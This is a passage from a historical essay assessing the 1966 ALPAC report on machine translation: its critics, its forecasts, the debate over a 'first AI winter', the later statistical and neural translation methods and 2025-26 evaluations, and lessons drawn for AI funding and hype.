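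JEIDA's *A Japanese View of Machine Translation* (1989) concludes that if the committee meant to forecast, it was wrong about both the growth of demand and the progress of the technology. It agrees with the committee about the need for basic research, but objects that the committee's view of English as the language of science was an American one. About 90 percent of translation in Japan was between Japanese and English, and roughly half of what companies translated for international trade was manuals and product catalogues. JEIDA valued the Japanese translation market at 800 billion yen a year.

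These estimates came from an industry association that stood to gain from a large market, and some are unreliable. The English version gives the volume of translation as 18 to 23 billion pages a year, which would cost more than fifty times 800 billion yen at the average fees it quotes. But the general point about demand does not depend on exact figures. An exporting country needs translation when few foreigners read its language, and the committee had no reason to consider that need because it looked only at American government readers.

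Hutchins also argues that the report reinforced an "Anglo-centric insularity" in American research while work on several languages continued in Europe and Japan. Official US interest eventually turned to Japan. In December 1989 the Academy that had published the ALPAC report hosted a meeting on translation from Japanese, recorded in the National Research Council's *Report of a Symposium on Japanese to English Machine Translation* (1990). In 1992 an American panel wrote in the *JTEC panel report on machine translation in Japan* that the Japanese saw machine translation as an important strategic technology.

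The foreign systems show that machine translation could be useful within about a decade of the report if the subject was narrow or customers were willing to edit the output. They do not show how much further American researchers would have got with steady funding. Météo did not attempt general scientific text, which the committee had said machines could not translate, and Japanese developers of the 1980s had much better computers as well as more money. The case that American research lost years is therefore fairly strong for commercial translation and for languages other than Russian, where American agencies had little interest to begin with. The case is weak for unedited translation of Russian science, because the Air Force remained a Systran customer and Sinaiko still found little improvement.

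### The "first AI winter"

Popular histories of artificial intelligence often present the ALPAC report as an early cause of the first AI winter, usually dated 1974 to 1980. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall sharply after the field fails to meet expectations. The standard account, found for example in the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge's history of the field, gives the main role to the Lighthill report of 1973. This British review preceded cuts to AI research in the United Kingdom and is said to have made funders elsewhere more sceptical.

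The historian Thomas Haigh rejects this account in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*. He accepts that American money for machine translation dried up after 1966, but finds no general decline in AI. Membership of SIGART, then the main American society for AI researchers, roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books during the 1970s. Haigh dates the real winter to the late 1980s, when a boom in expert systems (programs that applied rules taken from human specialists) collapsed. He calls that winter "a two-decade slump" in his follow-up column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

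Haigh's figures are good evidence of interest in AI but weaker evidence of funding, because a society can gain members while the leading laboratories in its field lose grants. He acknowledges that a few elite laboratories may have suffered in the 1970s. He attributes part of any such loss to Congress, which in 1973 barred the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) from funding work without a direct military use.

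Machine translation had a winter of its own, which began before the ALPAC report and lasted in the United States into the 1980s. Historians usually call the mid-1960s a golden age for AI. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in that decade than the rest of the world put together, most of it at MIT and Stanford, and the AI laboratories it supported were well funded while translation projects were closing. ARPA does not appear in the committee's list of agencies that paid for machine translation.

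## Sober assessment or premature pessimism, and the lessons drawn for AI

Whether the agencies were right to withdraw depends largely on whether the committee judged the technology correctly. Hutchins criticises several of the committee's methods but still thinks it was "quite right to be sceptical", because the quality of the translations was poor and did not seem to justify the agencies' spending. The best support for this view came from Yngve, who worked in the field. In a 1964 paper that the committee quoted, he wrote that the work had run into "a semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would have to wait until machines could "understand" the text. An official who read this had little reason to expect a usable service within the next few budget cycles.

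Titus argued the opposite in March 1967. He had talked to about a dozen people in the field and thought it premature to abandon support after "only twelve brief years". Lehmann drew a comparison with medicine, saying that if the heart surgeon Michael DeBakey devised a pump that did not succeed at once, his colleagues would keep experimenting rather than shelve it and return to theory.

That is a good argument against stopping experiments, but the committee had not recommended stopping them. It is a weaker argument for running machine translation services, because a patient with a failing heart has few alternatives, while the Air Force could send its documents to JPRS.

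The two sides were partly talking about different things. The committee made separate claims about how good machine translation was, whether the country needed it, how soon it would improve and what research would improve it. Some of these claims have held up better than others.

### Quality and need

The committee was mostly right about quality, though "no useful machine translation" was too absolute. Nelson (1967), covering the dispute for *Science*, reported that 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge had regularly used unedited machine translations over the previous two years, even though these were no cheaper there than human translation.

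The committee's claim about need has aged worst. It estimated that the country spent about $22 million a year on translation, and it was puzzled that anyone would pay to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry". But that figure covered only what people bought at prices between $9 and $66 per 1,000 words. People now use machines to translate web pages, messages and product listings that nobody would have paid a translator to handle. The committee's judgement was defensible for American agencies reading Russian but wrong for translation in general, as the needs of Japanese exporters showed within a few years.

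### The forecasts of 1966 and 1967

The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It conceded that nobody could rule out a sudden success, but thought one very unlikely.

Macdonald, the director of the Georgetown project, told Nelson that "freely usable machine translation" would arrive within four to five years, perhaps sooner. Titus reported that this would require $150,000 a year for a group as far along as Macdonald's, a quarter of what Pierce wanted for a single centre in computational linguistics. Macdonald expected new computers to help. His program had to sort the words of a text alphabetically, look them up and then restore their original order, whereas newer machines would probably give direct access to the dictionary. He also planned to store whole groups of words as dictionary entries.

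The deadline for his forecast passed in 1972 at the latest, and the forecast failed. He could fairly have objected that Georgetown had lost its government funding in 1963 and may never have received the money he asked for. But Systran, which came out of the same project, ran on better computers and had the Air Force as a customer, and in 1971 Sinaiko's editor still had to correct every sentence. Faster dictionary access made translation quicker and cheaper but did little to improve word choice.

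Yngve correctly predicted that fully automatic translation would eventually arrive and that advances in computing would make it cheap. He gave no date, so the passage of time could not prove him wrong. That made his forecast safer than Macdonald's but less useful to an agency drawing up a budget.

The committee's forecast was right for a long time. Systems for narrow subjects came within about a decade, but general text took much longer. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's work on speech recognition, Liberman (2010) describes machine translation as by then "quite workable in many applications". The committee was therefore clearly right that there was no "immediate" prospect of useful machine translation. Its claim that there was no "predictable" prospect also holds up fairly well, since most of the field had abandoned the method that eventually worked.

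### Linguistic theory and learning from text

Around 1990, IBM researchers built translation programs that learned from examples. They treated a French sentence as if it were an English sentence that a noisy telephone line had garbled, and had the program search for the English original. For a French sentence F, the program looked for the English sentence E with the highest value of

P(E) × P(F | E)

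P(E) is the probability that someone would write the English sentence E, which the program estimated by counting word sequences in English text. P(F | E) is the probability of the French sentence F given E. The program estimated this from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. In 1954 Garvin had to write a code specifying when *ugl-* meant "angle" and when "coal", whereas IBM's programs learned such choices from paired French and English sentences.

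The underlying idea was older than the ALPAC report. Liberman traces it to Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory and thinks the linguist Noam Chomsky did much to discredit it in 1957. Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not. Since presumably neither had ever occurred in English, he argued, any statistical model would have to reject both equally. Later work showed that a model can in fact give different probabilities to two sentences missing from its training data, because the data contains parts of them or similar words in similar positions.

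The committee's appendix on linguistics credited Chomsky and like-minded scholars with the most dramatic recent changes in the subject. By putting linguistics first, the committee backed a field whose leading theorist had rejected the statistical approach that later succeeded. Hockett, a committee member until December 1964, had come closer to that approach. When Jelinek was looking for his first university post, Hockett urged him to come to Cornell and apply information theory to linguistics. By the time Jelinek arrived in 1962, Hockett had lost interest and was composing operas.

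Pierce's warning that small experiments had been "seriously deceptive" has held up better. He thought researchers would run into the real problems only when they worked with a large enough grammar, dictionary and body of text. He was right about scale, but he expected linguists to use the text to test their grammars, whereas IBM later used it in place of most of the grammar.

Liberman thinks the committee's advice reflects a general doctrine that engineering ahead of the science wastes money. He thinks the history of the field refutes this doctrine, because decades of engineering produced tools that scientists can now use to study language. The doctrine fits Pierce better than the committee, which also wrote that machine-aided translation mostly needed "good engineering". It is also unclear whether a better recommendation in 1966 would have brought statistical translation much sooner. Statistical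 methods need large amounts of machine-readable text to learn from, and typists were still punching Russian articles onto cards by hand.

### Neural translation and the tests of 2025 and 2026

From 2016, Google and other companies replaced their statistical systems with neural networks. These networks learn from paired texts to convert a source sentence into numbers and then produce the translation piece by piece, using the whole sentence at each step. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine translation research led to attention and the transformer, two techniques on which today's large language models depend. The committee had thought the most important result of translation research was its effect on linguistics. These two techniques have been far more important, and nobody judging the research by early savings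 would have funded it.

Overstatement also continued. In 2018 a Microsoft team claimed to have matched human translators. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, considers this claim severely exaggerated.

The main public comparison is the shared task of the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which teams translate the same texts in a range of languages and subjects, and people evaluate the results (WMT, 2026). *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". By 2025 it had become difficult to find text hard enough to be a useful test, whereas in 1966 machines could translate little ordinary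 text well.

Machine translation has moved far from hand-written rules. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models translate in all 23 of the competition's language directions. The models now do much of their own postediting: they produced a translation, tried to refine it several times, then compared the versions in pairs and voted for the best.

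Machine translation in the committee's strict sense therefore exists, and people use it for general text every day. Scientific terminology remains a weak point. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that models in a competition on English and Turkish scientific texts were still well behind human experts at following expert terminology. The strongest baseline was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with better models, so the gap may already be smaller.

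Nelson ended his 1967 article by reassuring translators that machines were unlikely to take their jobs, at least for the present. Chechelnitsky and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 787 members of a British trade organisation for translators, in which 36 percent reported job losses from AI. The 19 professionals they interviewed tended to favour using the new tools, but only if a trained translator operated them, which is close to what the committee recommended.

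### Pierce on speech recognition, and the case for shared tests

Pierce was blunter when he wrote alone. In "Whither Speech Recognition?", a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* that Liberman quotes at length, he compared speech recognition researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He wrote that they built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, that nobody learned anything definite, and that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment".

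Pierce also argued that a machine could not transcribe general speech without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises the argument with the example of a noisy train, where native speakers of English can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners cannot. Listeners constantly guess at words from what they already know.

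The premise was sound, and Jelinek's approach used it. A statistical speech recogniser, like the translation programs, prefers word sequences that are likely in English. But counting sequences provided enough knowledge for many applications, so Pierce's condition was too strong. Bar-Hillel had made much the same mistake when he assumed that any program would need to know what a human reader knows.

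Furui writes that Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research because of Pierce's judgement and resumed it some years later, when a researcher named Itakura came from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. He writes that for about a decade, most American groups other than IBM's kept to very limited problems or stayed out of the field.

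According to Liberman, researchers answered Pierce's complaint with a method of testing. Jelinek's group compared programs on the same training and test material, using a score defined in advance. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted the method for a new speech programme at DARPA (formerly ARPA), where competing laboratories all took the same test. Some researchers complained that it felt like being back in kindergarten. But sponsors could see gradual progress, which justified steady funding for decades before the field had a very successful product.

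A shared test would have exposed the weakness of the 1954 demonstration, for which the developers chose the sentences themselves. Such a test is less reliable once developers can optimise for its score. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers warn that automatic scores may favour systems that generate several translations and choose among them with a scoring method, so the official ranking relies on human judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from the company Cohere, reports that older automatic measures no longer agree well with human judges. The model's developers instead used GPT-5.6 Sol to score adequacy and fluency separately, much as Carroll's raters had scored lost meaning and intelligibility.

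### When sceptics overreach

Bowman's paper concerns the opposite error of implying that current systems are much less capable than they are, which he calls underclaiming. One of his examples is a 2017 study showing that a few misleading sentences could fool programs that answered questions about a text. Researchers kept citing it as evidence about current systems, although by 2019 newer programs had halved the error rate. He also looked at ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed the weaknesses of language models, and found that none of them examined a model released after the summer of 2019.

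The newest machine translations in the ALPAC report were two years old when it appeared, yet people went on citing its conclusion for decades. Hutchins recalls that an interest in machine translation became "almost shameful", and that in 1996 many people still repeated the failure of machine translation as an indisputable fact. The committee had written about general scientific text and the near future, but others turned its conclusion into a permanent verdict on the technology.

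Bowman worries that critics who understate what a system can do will lose credibility. An operator who can see that a system works will not trust researchers who deny it, even when they correctly warn that it does harm. The scientists at Oak Ridge were in that operator's position when they read that useful machine translation did not exist. Someone has to repeat an old test on a current system to find out whether the result still holds.

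### Does hype bring on cuts?

The lesson people most often draw from the report is that exaggerated promises lead to funding cuts. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) uses this lesson to ask how the field can avoid another AI winter. It also says that the ALPAC and Lighthill reports mainly concerned research on artificial neural networks. This is wrong about ALPAC, because the committee was judging translation programs that used hand-written dictionaries and rules.

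Recent accounts are better, but several overstate how widely funding was cut. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that American funding for early AI fell significantly after the report, which described great enthusiasm and poor results. This description of the report is fair, since the committee called machine translations of general scientific text "uniformly discouraging". But the lost funding was for translation, while the leading AI laboratories were doing well. In July 2026 the news site Scroll.in published an excerpt from a book by Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) under a headline blaming poor machine translation for an AI winter that almost killed the technology, which is a stronger claim than the funding record supports.

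Chechelnitsky and colleagues give the most accurate account of the four. They mention the committee's support for machine aids, specify that the cuts affected translation research, and attribute the link with an AI winter to "many accounts". But they leave out that the committee gave as much weight to how cheap human translators were as to the poor quality of machine translation.

The lesson is partly true. Macdonald admitted to Nelson that past exaggeration had turned many people against machine translation. Nelson also reported that sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and spending less for four or five years, so the disappointment came before the report. People in the field still feared a similar report in 1984, when Margaret King introduced a conference panel on when the next ALPAC report was due. But disappointment could do so much damage only because the research depended on a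 few government sponsors, who had another way to get their translations and heard from few satisfied users.

### How far the comparison with AI in 2026 goes

Those conditions do not hold for AI in late 2026. Companies now pay for most of the research on the strongest models, so a committee could not end it by persuading officials at three agencies. Companies can also lose interest, as Itek did within months of opening its translation centre, but they can keep research going for reasons a government committee would never accept. Jelinek (2009) recalls that IBM took up speech recognition because it feared customers might one day stop needing faster computers, and speech recognition would use a lot of computing. IBM had no proof of demand for dictation machines, yet its speech research led to statistical translation.

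More than a billion people use AI, whereas machine translation at Oak Ridge had fewer than two dozen regular readers. AI's users can judge for themselves whether it helps them, but they are less able to judge whether it is accurate. As Carroll's undergraduates found, a translation can read smoothly and still mislead. Readers could at least tell from clumsy machine output that they needed to be careful, but they seldom can from the output of current models.

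Progress is also much faster now. Sinaiko found little improvement between 1964 and 1971, whereas the WMT organisers wrote that translation was not solved and within a year were calling for harder tests. The main flaw Titus found in the ALPAC report was that its sample was two years old, which would be a far more serious flaw in a report on AI today.

The forecasts of the 1960s are a reason to judge whether a technology will arrive separately from when it will arrive. Macdonald missed his deadline by decades, but Yngve was still right that the technology would come. A missed deadline today would likewise be weak evidence that a capability will never arrive. The committee was right about the near term, but that gave the agencies just as little basis for predicting the state of machine translation in 1990.
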